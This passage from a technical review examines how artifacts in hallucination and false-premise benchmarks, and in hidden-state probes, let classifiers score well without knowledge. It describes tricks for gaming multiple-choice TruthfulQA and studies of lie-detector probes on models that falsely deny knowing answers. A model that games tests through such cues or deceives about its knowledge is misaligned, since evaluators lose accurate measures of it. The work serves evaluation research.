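| HaluEval QA | true and invented answers | 94.4% | 0.973 |
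| MedHallu | true and invented medical answers | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | true and false answers | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | sentences without the text they refer to | 62.2% | 0.641 |
| SNLI | sentences without the caption | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| FEVER | claims without the evidence | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| VitaminC | claims without the evidence | 58.3% | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | multiple-choice answers | 75.0% | 0.542 |
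| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| RTE | sentences without the text they refer to | 48.7% | 0.500 |

HaluEval QA has the strongest cue, and nearly all of it comes from the invented answers being longer. Without the features for length and word variety, the AUROC drops to 0.544. HaluBench, a later benchmark, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and the six features predict those items' labels with an AUROC of 0.971. In MedHallu, which pairs the conclusions of medical papers with answers invented by a model, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.710, and the other features add a good deal.

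Accuracy can mislead when the labels are unbalanced. The 75.0% for OpenBookQA is no better than calling every option wrong, because three of the four options for each question are wrong. A result near 0.5 may not rule out a cue if the dataset is small. RTE has only 277 items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so it could have as strong a cue as VitaminC.

The six features label 54.8% of FEVER's claims correctly, while the claim-only classifier of 2020 reached 79.1%. Part of that gap may come from knowledge, but the features also ignore phrases such as "failed to" and "refused to", which Schuster and colleagues found to be strong cues. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model of 4 billion parameters that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone. Some of its advantage over the six features surely comes from knowledge, since a model can often tell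 that an answer is false without reading the question. The six features use no knowledge but miss some artifacts, so they give a low estimate of how well artifacts predict the labels. A pretrained classifier gives a higher estimate, but an unknown part of it comes from knowledge.

### An earlier flaw in TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues audited a version of TruthfulQA that had already been repaired. The older multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and several wrong ones. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that one could guess many of the correct answers without seeing the question.

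One question is about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Two of the four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. Another trick is to pick the option that differs most from the others, which scored 73% on 256 questions where random guessing would score 22.4%. Turner estimated that the two tricks together could reach 79.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when he had it apply them without seeing the questions.

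Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain that the flaw arose because they had designed the benchmark for free-text answers. They had included many paraphrases so that markers could recognize each answer in different wordings, but these made poor multiple-choice options. Their new version has only two options per question, so there is no odd one out, but the difference in negation remained. The six features would also have missed the older flaw, because they describe one answer at a time and the flaw lay in how the answers related to each other.

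### What carries over to false premises

None of these datasets tests whether a model notices a false premise in a question. BoolQ contains questions, but its labels are the answers yes and no. The others contain answers, claims and sentences. The audit by Namjoo and colleagues also leaves out the false-premise datasets built by the teams of Zhu, Daswani, Hu and Yuan.

The procedure can also be applied to false-premise questions, with one change. An auditor of HaluEval can withhold the question from the classifier, but a false-premise question contains its whole error in one sentence, so the auditor could withhold the names instead. "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" would become "Where in PLACE did PERSON die?" A classifier that still separates questions with planted false premises from sound ones must be using the frame.

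In Syn-(QA)2, sound and false questions share their frames, so the classifier in this audit would necessarily score at chance. In Zhu and colleagues' dataset, the audit would mainly measure the corrections that people made by hand after the swap. For example, changing "in New York City" to "in the *Mona Lisa*" adds a "the" that only the false version has. This kind of audit could not test Baxi's invented experts, because his protocol has no sound counterparts to compare them with.

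Negation will probably matter less for these questions than it does in FEVER, since an entity swap doesn't add a "not". When a language model writes the false items, its prompt could introduce cues. Proebsting and Poliak noticed that many giveaway words came directly from the prompt, so an example in the instructions for writing false premises might reappear in hundreds of those premises.

### What an audit can prove

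A classifier's high score shows that a cue is available, but not that a particular model used it. On HaluEval QA, Turner found that a single rule that calls any answer longer than 27 characters invented is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on the same task, so it can't have relied on length nearly as much. With D = 0.626 and c = 0.933, the correction k = (D − c)/(1 − c) implies that GPT-3.5 knew about −460% of the facts. This result is impossible because the formula is valid only if the model uses the cue as well as the baseline does.

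An audit can still give a range for the share of answers a model knows, though it can't show where in that range the model falls. Suppose a model judges the TruthfulQA answers one at a time and gets 80% right. If it ignores the six cues and guesses at random when it doesn't know, it knows 60% of the answers. If it uses the cues as well as the classifier does, c is 0.378 and it knows 36%.

The amount of training matters because an audit classifier learns from thousands of labelled items, while a model under test may see none. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained a language model on small samples from COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. With 8 to 32 examples, the model did about as well on items without answer-only cues as on items with them. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% on items with the cues and 80.0% on items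 without them.

A detector trained on a flawed dataset is therefore likely to learn the flaw. Namjoo and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using the full TruthfulQA, and tested them on 131 new pairs with the stylistic cues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and full of negations and the true ones were short and direct. Five of the nine scored below 50%, and the worst scored 26.7%. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, all nine scored above 50%. The reversed pairs are a harsh test, though. The instructions for writing them included the sample answer "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints", which is hard for anyone to follow.

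A dataset can contain artifacts even if a classifier that sees only part of the input scores low on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each caption in SNLI and another to the sentence about it. Code word A with B meant that the sentence was true, A with F that it was false, and so on, so neither word revealed the label by itself. A classifier that receives only the caption or only the sentence can't use the code, but one that receives both can label every item correctly from the code words alone.

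They then looked for a similar effect in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% without the captions and 74.6% with only the last noun of each caption. The second classifier correctly labelled 15% of the items that the first had got wrong. For example, with "camera" added, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as false. People near a camera in photo captions are often smiling at it, although a person would see no contradiction between a camera and a crying boy.

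Cues that depend on both the question and the answer were also the stronger ones in the COPA experiment. Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer and found that a model that also saw the question could still choose correctly 78% of the time. They treated the items that most models solved this way as containing such a cue. With 8 training examples, their model scored 83.0% on those items and 55.7% on the others, although an answer-only audit would have found almost no effect. Some of that difference may reflect real knowledge of which events go together.

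An entity swap can produce the same pattern as the code words. Lennon died in New York and Bach died in Leipzig. Swapping the cities gives two questions with false premises, so each of the four names occurs once in a sound question and once in a false one. A classifier that counts single words would score at chance. A language model trained on text about both men could still detect that Bach and New York rarely appear together, without recalling where Bach died. An audit classifier would need information about which names usually appear together to detect that cue, and such information is hard to separate from knowledge of the facts.

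## Experiments that vary how the falsehood is made

An experiment can help show whether a model uses the cues that an audit finds. The researcher makes several falsehoods from one fact by different methods and compares how often a model catches each one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the same every time, so any difference in how often it catches them must come from something else. The model may be reacting to a trace of the method, or some of the falsehoods may be less plausible, and many experiments change both at once.

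### Six false versions of one fact

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues made six false versions of each fact by replacing its object, which amounts to an experiment of this kind. Four of them vary whether the new object is close to the subject or distant, and whether it is of the same type as the original object, like Liverpool, or of another type, like the *Mona Lisa*. An object counts as close if a chain of at most five links in the knowledge graph connects it to the subject. The other two versions use distant objects and vary whether the new object fills the same relation for someone else, such as the place where another person died. All six questions have the same wording apart from the new object and any grammatical corrections.

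A pilot with 1,000 triples revealed some obvious traces of the substitution. The program replaced every occurrence of a name, so a question about whether the character Daredevil appears in the work *Daredevil* became "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" Anyone could reject that question without having heard of Daredevil. Zhu and colleagues then excluded triples in which the subject's name contains the object's name.

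The full set covers 14,860 facts about art, people and places. Ten models from 2023 and 2024 answered yes-or-no versions of the questions, and eight also answered open versions, such as "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" A language model trained as a judge marked the open answers and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a test set. The table gives the average share of false premises that the models rejected.

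| New object | Art, yes/no | People, yes/no | Place, yes/no | Art, open | People, open | Place, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, same type | 69.8% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Close, other type | 82.9% | 75.1% | 86.2% | 48.2% | 56.4% | 61.8% |
| Distant, same type | 78.1% | 76.3% | 84.2% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| Distant, other type | 87.9% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 67.8% |
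| Distant, same relation | 73.8% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 49.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| Distant, other relation | 86.7% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 55.0% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

In Art, average yes-or-no accuracy rose from 69.8% when the false object was close and of the same type to 87.9% when it was distant and of another type. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 98.8%. A model that relied only on knowing where Lennon died would reject Liverpool and the *Mona Lisa* equally often as the place of his death, so something else must have contributed to the increase.

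Part of the difference comes from distance alone. When the type stayed the same, a distant object raised average accuracy by 8 to 13 points, depending on the domain. In the questions about people, GPT-4 rejected 78.3% of close objects and 94.1% of distant ones. Both kinds of object fit the sentence, and the main difference is how strongly the two names are connected. We would expect this pattern if models were reacting to unusual pairings of names. The contrast may understate the effect, because many of the "close" objects are not very close. In Art, only 40% of the close objects of the same type had a direct link to the subject, and for most models accuracy rose with the number of links separating the object from the subject.

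Changing the type of a distant object added another 9 to 10 points. Most of that increase is probably due to implausibility, but replacing a city with a painting can also make a sentence awkward, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

If a model either knows a fact and uses it or doesn't know it at all, GPT-4 knew at most 87.4% of the Art facts in its test. Its score of 98.8% would then overstate its knowledge by at least 11 points. But a close object may instead mislead a model that does know the fact. Zhu and colleagues interpret their results this way, describing close objects as more confusing. The test has no neutral replacement for comparison, so its results can't show whether Liverpool lowers the score or the *Mona Lisa* raises it.

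Knowledge can also be partial. A model that rates New York as likely but Liverpool as possible might accept Liverpool and still reject a painting. Some close swaps may also be true by accident, because a film has many cast members and a knowledge graph may not list them all. A model that accepted such a premise would be marked wrong even though the premise was true.

### The screen and the models that like to say yes

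The best way to decide between these explanations would be to test facts the model doesn't know. A model must know a fact to be misled about it, so any remaining difference between the swaps would have to come from something else. But Zhu and colleagues tried to exclude such facts by keeping only those a model affirmed when asked the true yes-or-no question.

Baichuan2-13B affirmed 90.2% of the true Art questions, GPT-4 64.9% and Llama2-13B 19.1%. Ignorance alone can't explain Llama2-13B's low figure, since random guessing would affirm about half. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some models are biased toward one of the two answers.

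This preference distorts the comparison between models. With close objects of the same type, Llama2-13B rejected 87.6% of the false Art premises and Baichuan2-13B only 41.4%. But a model that ignored the questions and said yes 19.1% of the time would reject 80.9% of the false premises, only about 7 points fewer than Llama2-13B. One that said yes 90.2% of the time would reject 9.8%, about 32 points fewer than Baichuan2-13B. GPT-4's margin is 52 points. These margins are rough, because each model was tested only on false versions of facts it had affirmed, but they reverse the order of the two weaker models.

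A fixed bias toward yes or no can't explain the differences between swaps, because it would affect all six versions equally. Baichuan2-13B's rejection rate rose from 41.4% for close objects of the same type to 66.9% for distant objects of another type. The model answered yes so often that it must have passed the screen on many facts it hadn't learned. At least some of the rise therefore probably comes from those facts, which suggests that implausible or unusual pairings help a model reject false statements about facts it hasn't learned.

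### Judging a premise and answering the question

The choice of swap made less difference when the models had to answer an open question. For the eight models that took both tests, the gap in Art between the distant object of another type and the close object of the same type was 20 points with yes-or-no questions and 7 points with open ones. The gap fell from 23 points to 18 in People and from 21 to 13 in Place. On the open Art questions, Llama 3 8B did worse on absurd premises, rejecting 55.6% of premises with a close object of another type, compared with 64.4% of premises with a close object of the same type.

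So a cue that helps a model judge a premise may not help much when the model is answering a question. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern with invented names in *PhantomBench*. For each name, they asked "Does X exist?" as well as questions that presuppose X exists, such as "What does X mean?", "When was X established?" and "Where did X happen?" They counted any response other than declining to answer as a hallucination. They used another language model to grade the responses, after checking its grades on 120 responses against those of four human annotators.

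Six models took the full test of more than 60,000 names. They hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. In tests on a smaller set of invented terms, the gap was sometimes far larger:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
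| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning setting | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

The name is the same in every column, so whatever made it look unfamiliar was present each time. GPT-OSS nearly always recognized that a term didn't exist when asked, but usually invented an origin for it when the question presupposed one. A model could therefore use a cue to pass a test that asks whether a premise is false, yet ignore the same cue in an ordinary request. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't show this pattern on invented events and works, where it hallucinated about equally often when asked whether they existed (29.3%) and what they referred to (28.6%).

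Jung and Gonen used one method to make technical terms and another to make events and works, so any difference in scores could come from the method or from the kind of thing the name refers to. The differences were small. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate on questions about meaning was 36% for terms and 31% for events and works. On questions about place, it was 26% for terms and 30% for events and works.

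Their check against the text corpus creates one cue that an ordinary mistake would lack, because a model with a search tool will probably find nothing about the names either. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often declined to answer about invented names after searching the web. If a supervisor wrongly places Lennon's death in Liverpool, the model gets no such cue, because a search for Lennon and Liverpool returns plenty of pages.

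Some models also did well because they declined often. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest hallucination rates of the six models, at 7.3% and 9.1%, but they tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Jung and Gonen also found that 11 of 64 sampled refusals contained false claims about related things.

### Swapped words against a coherent passage

Entity swaps leave the rest of the text unchanged, and that text may no longer fit. Researchers can test whether this matters by comparing a swap with a falsehood written from scratch. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with passages of evidence in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. Earlier researchers had swapped names in such passages, found that models mostly ignored the altered passages, and concluded that models rely on what they have already learned even when the evidence contradicts it.

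Xie and colleagues first had a model answer a question from memory and write a short background passage supporting its answer. They then produced false evidence in two ways. For the swap, they replaced the answer in the passage with a random name of the same type, as in "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." For the coherent version, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a false answer. One such passage makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions its royal palace and an official government website. A separate model checked that each generated passage supported its answer. The tested model then read the evidence and chose between its original answer, the false one and "uncertain".

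When the evidence came from a swap, the models tended to keep their original answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. Asked for the capital of the USA after reading the sentence about London, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. When the evidence was a coherent passage, the models mostly accepted the false answer, which reversed the earlier conclusion. Given two such passages and no evidence for the original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding "uncertain" responses.

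This is fairly direct evidence that a construction artifact can matter, because the models knew the same things in both conditions. The likely cue is the leftover detail, since a reader can notice that the Washington Monument belongs with Washington and not London. The detail might instead help the model recall the right answer, in which case the model would still be using its knowledge. Either way, the test would be easier than catching a real mistake, because a person who believed that London was the capital would be unlikely to mention the Washington Monument in support.

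Besides changing coherence, the generated passages add arguments for the false answer, while a swapped passage keeps its arguments for the true one. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage for each answer, it chose the false answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the false passage down to the answer alone, the rate fell to 18.8%. The short version contains no leftover details that clash with the false answer, so the drop must come from the missing argument or the shorter length. A cleaner experiment would keep the swapped sentence and replace only the clashing detail, for example by changing the Washington Monument to Nelson's Column in a passage about London.

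The result probably applies less strongly to false premises in questions, because a question is much shorter than a passage and has less room for leftovers, although "borough" in "Which borough of Liverpool?" would be one. The models were also told to answer from the evidence. A model that kept its original answer had disregarded the passage, but it hadn't necessarily noticed the tampering.

### Dates, doses and comical names

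In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. They took documents that answer a question, such as Wikipedia articles and drug information pages, and changed the answer in the text. They moved years by up to 100 in either direction and multiplied doses, sports records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They then asked a model the question and gave it the altered document.

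Models adopted the altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. The rate also varied by model. When GPT-4o's answer from memory was correct, it still switched to the document's false one 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus.

Two of the printed examples show how a model can reject a large error without knowing the fact. The first question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg and returned to its own wrong answer. The second question asks when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee. The correct year is 1976, and GPT-4o's own answer was 1975. It accepted 1965 but rejected 1899 and 2053.

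These examples show an effect of plausibility. Moving a year by 11 or by 77 leaves much the same trace in the text, but a rough idea of when someone lived is enough to reject the larger change. The smallest shift in the committee example is 11 years, so it doesn't cover one-year shifts like the one Yuan and colleagues made to Einstein's Nobel Prize. The prompt also told the model to use the documents that contained the false statements. A user's question comes without that instruction, so the rates can't be carried over to false premises, although larger date shifts are probably easier to catch there too.

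Wu and colleagues also altered names, and some of these examples do seem to show a construction artifact. They made slight, significant and comical changes to each name, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. When asked without a document who partnered Whitney Jones in a tennis doubles draw, GPT-4o wrongly named someone else. When given a document with the name "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it answered "Sandy Gumulya", which is correct. Similarly, it didn't know that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Simferopol, but gave that answer after reading that he was born in "Simpsonsopolis".

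In both cases, the model went from a wrong answer to the right one after reading a falsehood. The comical name probably kept enough of the original for GPT-4o to recover it, though another part of the document may have helped. The right answer would be scored as resisting false information, even though the model hadn't known the fact before reading the document. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a method of making falsehoods can give away the answer.

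A false document can surprise a model, but so can an accurate one when the model doesn't know the answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a *ClashEval* test of AdaCAD, a method that gives a document more weight the more it departs from what the model expected. With Llama-3.1-8B, AdaCAD had the second-highest score on unaltered documents, but on altered ones it scored 12 points below a model that simply read the document. Similarly, a model that disputed every surprising premise would catch many planted errors but also object to many true statements.

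### Four levels of plausibility

While Xie and colleagues changed the recipe, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, kept it much the same and changed the plausibility. They collected 540 false claims, each of which says that some invented thing belongs to a larger group. Claude models expanded handwritten examples into candidate claims at four levels:

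- Highly plausible claims describe ordinary events, such as a pop group adding a member.
- Moderately plausible claims describe something unusual but feasible.
- Implausible claims depart sharply from what people expect but break no firm rule. One concerns an electronic computer that is 20,000 years old.
- Impossible claims contradict a definition, a fixed rule or a law of nature. One concerns the largest prime number.

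Each model first judged the claims on its own and could accept, reject or be uncertain about them. Then five agents running on the same model discussed each claim for ten rounds with a sixth agent that promoted the claim. All six could search a simulated web to which the promoter added supporting articles. The table gives the average acceptance for four Qwen3 models.

| Level | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after ten rounds |
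|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Moderately plausible | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible | 0.4% | 83.9% |
| Impossible | 0.0% | 82.4% |

The models accepted less plausible claims less often, with the biggest drop between unusual claims and hard-to-believe ones. A model can reject a claim that some number is the largest prime if it knows that there is no largest prime, even if it knows nothing about the invented number. To refute a claim that someone is a new member of a pop group, it has to know who is in the group. A test made up of impossible premises would therefore largely measure general knowledge, even if the premises contained no trace of how they were made.

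Each level contains different claims, so the levels may also differ in subject. The Qwen models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce but only 72.4% of those about mathematics. If many of the impossible claims are mathematical, part of the difference between levels comes from the subject. The order of the levels also doesn't hold for every model. After five rounds, agents running on Llama-3.1-8B accepted 56.9% of impossible claims and 50.5% of implausible ones.

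Acceptance under direct questioning is low partly because of how Yu and colleagues chose the claims. They gave the candidates to Qwen3-4B and discarded every claim it accepted. The larger Qwen models probably make similar judgments, so they would reject most of the remaining claims too. This selection also makes the highly plausible claims less representative, because the most convincing ones were the most likely to be accepted and discarded.

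### Fixed templates and free wording

The evidence on templates is weaker. Zhu and colleagues criticize Yuan and colleagues' fixed templates for limiting the variety of the questions, so they had GPT-4 write an open question for each fact. One model family appears in both studies, with very different results. Llama-2-13b handled 24.3% of Yuan and colleagues' templated false premises correctly, while its chat version rejected between 86% and 99% of the false premises in Zhu and colleagues' open questions, depending on the domain and the swap.

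The difference between the two studies' results cannot be attributed to the wording, because the studies also used different facts, different falsehoods and different ways of marking the answers. They screened the facts differently as well. Yuan and colleagues kept facts that the model could state, while Zhu and colleagues kept those that it affirmed. This model affirmed few facts because it tended to say no, and a model with that tendency may also be quick to dispute premises in open questions.

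Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, raise a different objection to mechanical editing. They criticize a question set that Daswani and colleagues made by swapping similar people or things in questions that take several steps to answer. For example, the method can exchange Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson because Wikipedia lists both as American public health doctors. They argue that such swaps can produce unnatural questions, and that it is often unclear whether the new premise is false or merely impossible to verify. Unnatural wording would make an item easier to flag, while an unverifiable premise would penalize a model for not disputing something that might be true. Because one fault raises the score and the other lowers it, the average could look normal even when both are present.

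For their own 700 questions, they had a Claude model extract facts from Wikipedia pages and write questions with false premises directly. A reviewer then chose the best ones, checked them against the source and sometimes rewrote them. This avoids the awkward wording that a swap leaves, but text that a model writes freely has its own recurring patterns, such as GPT-4's tendency to put people in swimming pools.

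To measure the effect of a template, a researcher would have to write the same false premise in the template and in free wording, write a sound version of each in the same style, and put all four questions to the same model. If the template helps the model detect the falsehood, the gap between hits and false challenges should be larger for the templated pair. If the template only makes the model challenge more premises, true or false, both rates should rise together.

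## What probes of hidden states find beyond the words themselves

A model may answer a false-premise question as asked even though its hidden states contain signs that something is wrong with the question. Researchers train probes on hidden states to find those signs, and the probes often separate faulty questions from sound ones almost perfectly. But much of that success may come from the questions' wording, which hidden states also encode.

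### Training a probe

Researchers typically train these probes on a few hundred labelled questions. They use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but hasn't begun to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each layer's hidden state is a list of 2,304 numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression with one weight for each number.

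A simpler method uses the difference of means. The researcher averages the hidden states of the faulty training questions and subtracts the average for the sound ones:

d = mean(h for faulty questions) − mean(h for sound questions)

The score of a new question is d · h, which is high when its hidden state h lies far along the direction d.

Neither method specifies which feature the probe should use. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a hidden state contains more numbers than there are training examples, many directions fit the training data, and the probe can end up using any feature that works well enough. For example, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Classifiers given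 only the question's text reached 94.0% to 95.2%, because nearly all the questions about later events named a year.

A common check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and six datasets in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, and the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52. As in the dataset audits, this check rules out chance but can't show whether the probe relies on wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the words as well as their link to any knowledge.

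### Features that truth probes learned by accident

Researchers have also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, or lies from honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues list earlier probes of this kind that turned out to track negation, writing style, or how probable the text was.

Text probability matters most for planted premises, because an entity swap can create an unusual pairing of names. A model's hidden states probably encode that the pairing is unusual, so a probe could flag the swap from that signal alone.

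von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth goes against a feature that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. This makes a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt assigns the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
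- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Eight earlier probes each failed on at least one of the datasets. A new probe passed all three tests after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions, so the training data was at least part of the problem. Several earlier probes were trained on data in which the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the prompt alone revealed the label.

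Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe can also depend on the wording of the reply. They studied cases in which a model denies knowing something it has been shown to know. They could identify these lies with an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without hidden states. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which on Llama-3.3-70B left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On these identical replies, their three main directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could.

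Another direction came from contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. But a text classifier could tell the two groups of training questions apart 95% of the time.

### What a word counter already finds

The simplest control for wording is a text-only baseline. On SelfAware, Kamiński and colleagues got 0.94 from a text-only classifier, compared with 0.87 for Wagner's word counter. They used TF-IDF, which counts words but gives less weight to those that appear in many questions.

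They got the same 0.94 on KUQ, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Both datasets combine answerable questions from collections of factual trivia with separately written unanswerable ones, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", so a classifier can do well by recognizing trivia.

Both teams used SelfAware, but their text-only scores differ by 0.07, possibly because Kamiński and colleagues had about twice as many questions and weighted the words differently. Each score is a lower limit on how much the wording reveals.

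To reduce the problem, Wagner repeated his tests on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions in which people have marked the false presuppositions. He used 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across his five models, which have 2 to 14 billion parameters.

| What the detector uses | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
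| Hidden states, trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference of means | – | 0.74–0.78 |
| Confidence in the answer, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model's estimate of whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model's judgement of whether the premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |

Most of the near-perfect result on SelfAware disappears on CREPE, as Wagner acknowledges. The remaining result is moderate, but it is better than both the word counter and everything he could get from the models' outputs. The simpler difference of means did better than the trained probe, perhaps because the probe learns more than 2,000 weights from about 500 questions and fits some peculiarities of those questions.

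The score of 0.59 probably understates the cues in CREPE. Most words occur only a few times in 500 short questions, so a word counter can't learn much from them. A better text classifier might close some of the gap, and general implausibility might account for some of the rest.

Another of Wagner's experiments shows that the SelfAware probe's output depends little on whether the model knows the answer. He trained a version on unanswerable questions and only those answerable ones that the model had got right. The probe still grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones and separated them from the unanswerable questions at 0.97 to 0.98. Wagner concludes that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will get the answer right. But a probe that only recognized trivia would give the same result, because the questions the model got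 right and wrong come from the same sources.

#### Scoring a probe by its gain

Kazei reports each probe's gain over the best of four baselines. One counts words, another uses numerical features of the text, and the other two add the question's subject area and expected difficulty. The questions come from ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions that Kazei built. The probes predict how a small model will respond to a question, not whether the question contains a false premise.

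In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. On obscure questions about events before the training cutoff, it did 2.5 points worse. These comparisons slightly favor the probe, because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers for it but the best of only four baselines.

The probe was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Its gain was 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between test runs. On Qwen, the probe was detecting the opening that the model was about to write, which isn't in the question's text but isn't quite knowledge of a fact either. Kazei checked which words the probe's direction makes more likely, and the top ten were all forms of "as", the first word of the model's usual refusal,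 "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei pushed hidden states along this direction, nearly all of the previously wrong answers began that way, but only about a third became refusals.

The gain also varies by model. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the probe for correct answers beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B and by 4.4 on Qwen3-1.7B. The gain was only 5.8 points on a larger Qwen model, so size doesn't explain the difference.

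By this measure, the AUROCs above show a larger gain over the word counter on CREPE, at 0.10 to 0.19, than on SelfAware. Kamiński and colleagues' probes score about 0.995 on SelfAware against 0.94 for the words, a gain of 0.055 out of a possible 0.06. The earlier correction for cues, (D − c)/(1 − c), becomes (A − B)/(1 − B) when A is the probe's AUROC and B is the baseline's. It gives 92% for SelfAware and 24% to 46% for CREPE, which reverses the order. Both calculations assume that the baseline captures all the cues. This assumption matters most when the baseline is already close to 1.0, because even a small cue that the word counter missed would then look like a lot of knowledge.

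Probes of hidden states sometimes do almost no better than simple baselines. Kamiński and colleagues built conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one at a time, and trained probes to detect whether the model had enough information yet. The probes scored 0.925 to 0.935, compared with 0.91 for a word counter and 0.934 for a turn's position in the conversation alone.

#### Names that are obviously invented

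A perfect score can also come from an easy dataset. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones to Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onward. They tested the probe on questions left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorized the labels.

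But the names of the invented things, such as "Norlandia", make it obvious that they don't exist. One of the team's other detectors was right 83% of the time using only the size of the vector that represents the name before the model processes it.

Galeone and colleagues argue that the signal isn't just a surface feature, because a single component of the model also separated obscure real things from well-known ones, with a score of 0.993. This is good evidence that the model represents how familiar a name is, but not that it represents which things exist. Familiarity would not help with Lennon and Liverpool, because both names are famous.

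The researchers also wrote subtler questions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, but the perfect score doesn't cover these. The model declined to answer 13% of the subtler questions, compared with 40% of a new set with obviously invented names.

A perfect probe also doesn't mean that the model uses the information. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference-of-means direction to the hidden states, the model refused fewer questions about invented things rather than more.

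### Removing what the words predict

A text-only baseline shows that cues exist, but not whether the probe depends on them. Residualization addresses this by removing the part of each hidden state that the words predict. Let t be a question's word counts and h its hidden state. The researcher fits a linear map W that predicts h from t on the training questions, then trains the probe on what is left:

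h′ = h − Wt

For instance, if the word "universe" tends to shift the hidden state in a certain way, the map learns that shift and subtracts it from the hidden state of every question that contains the word.

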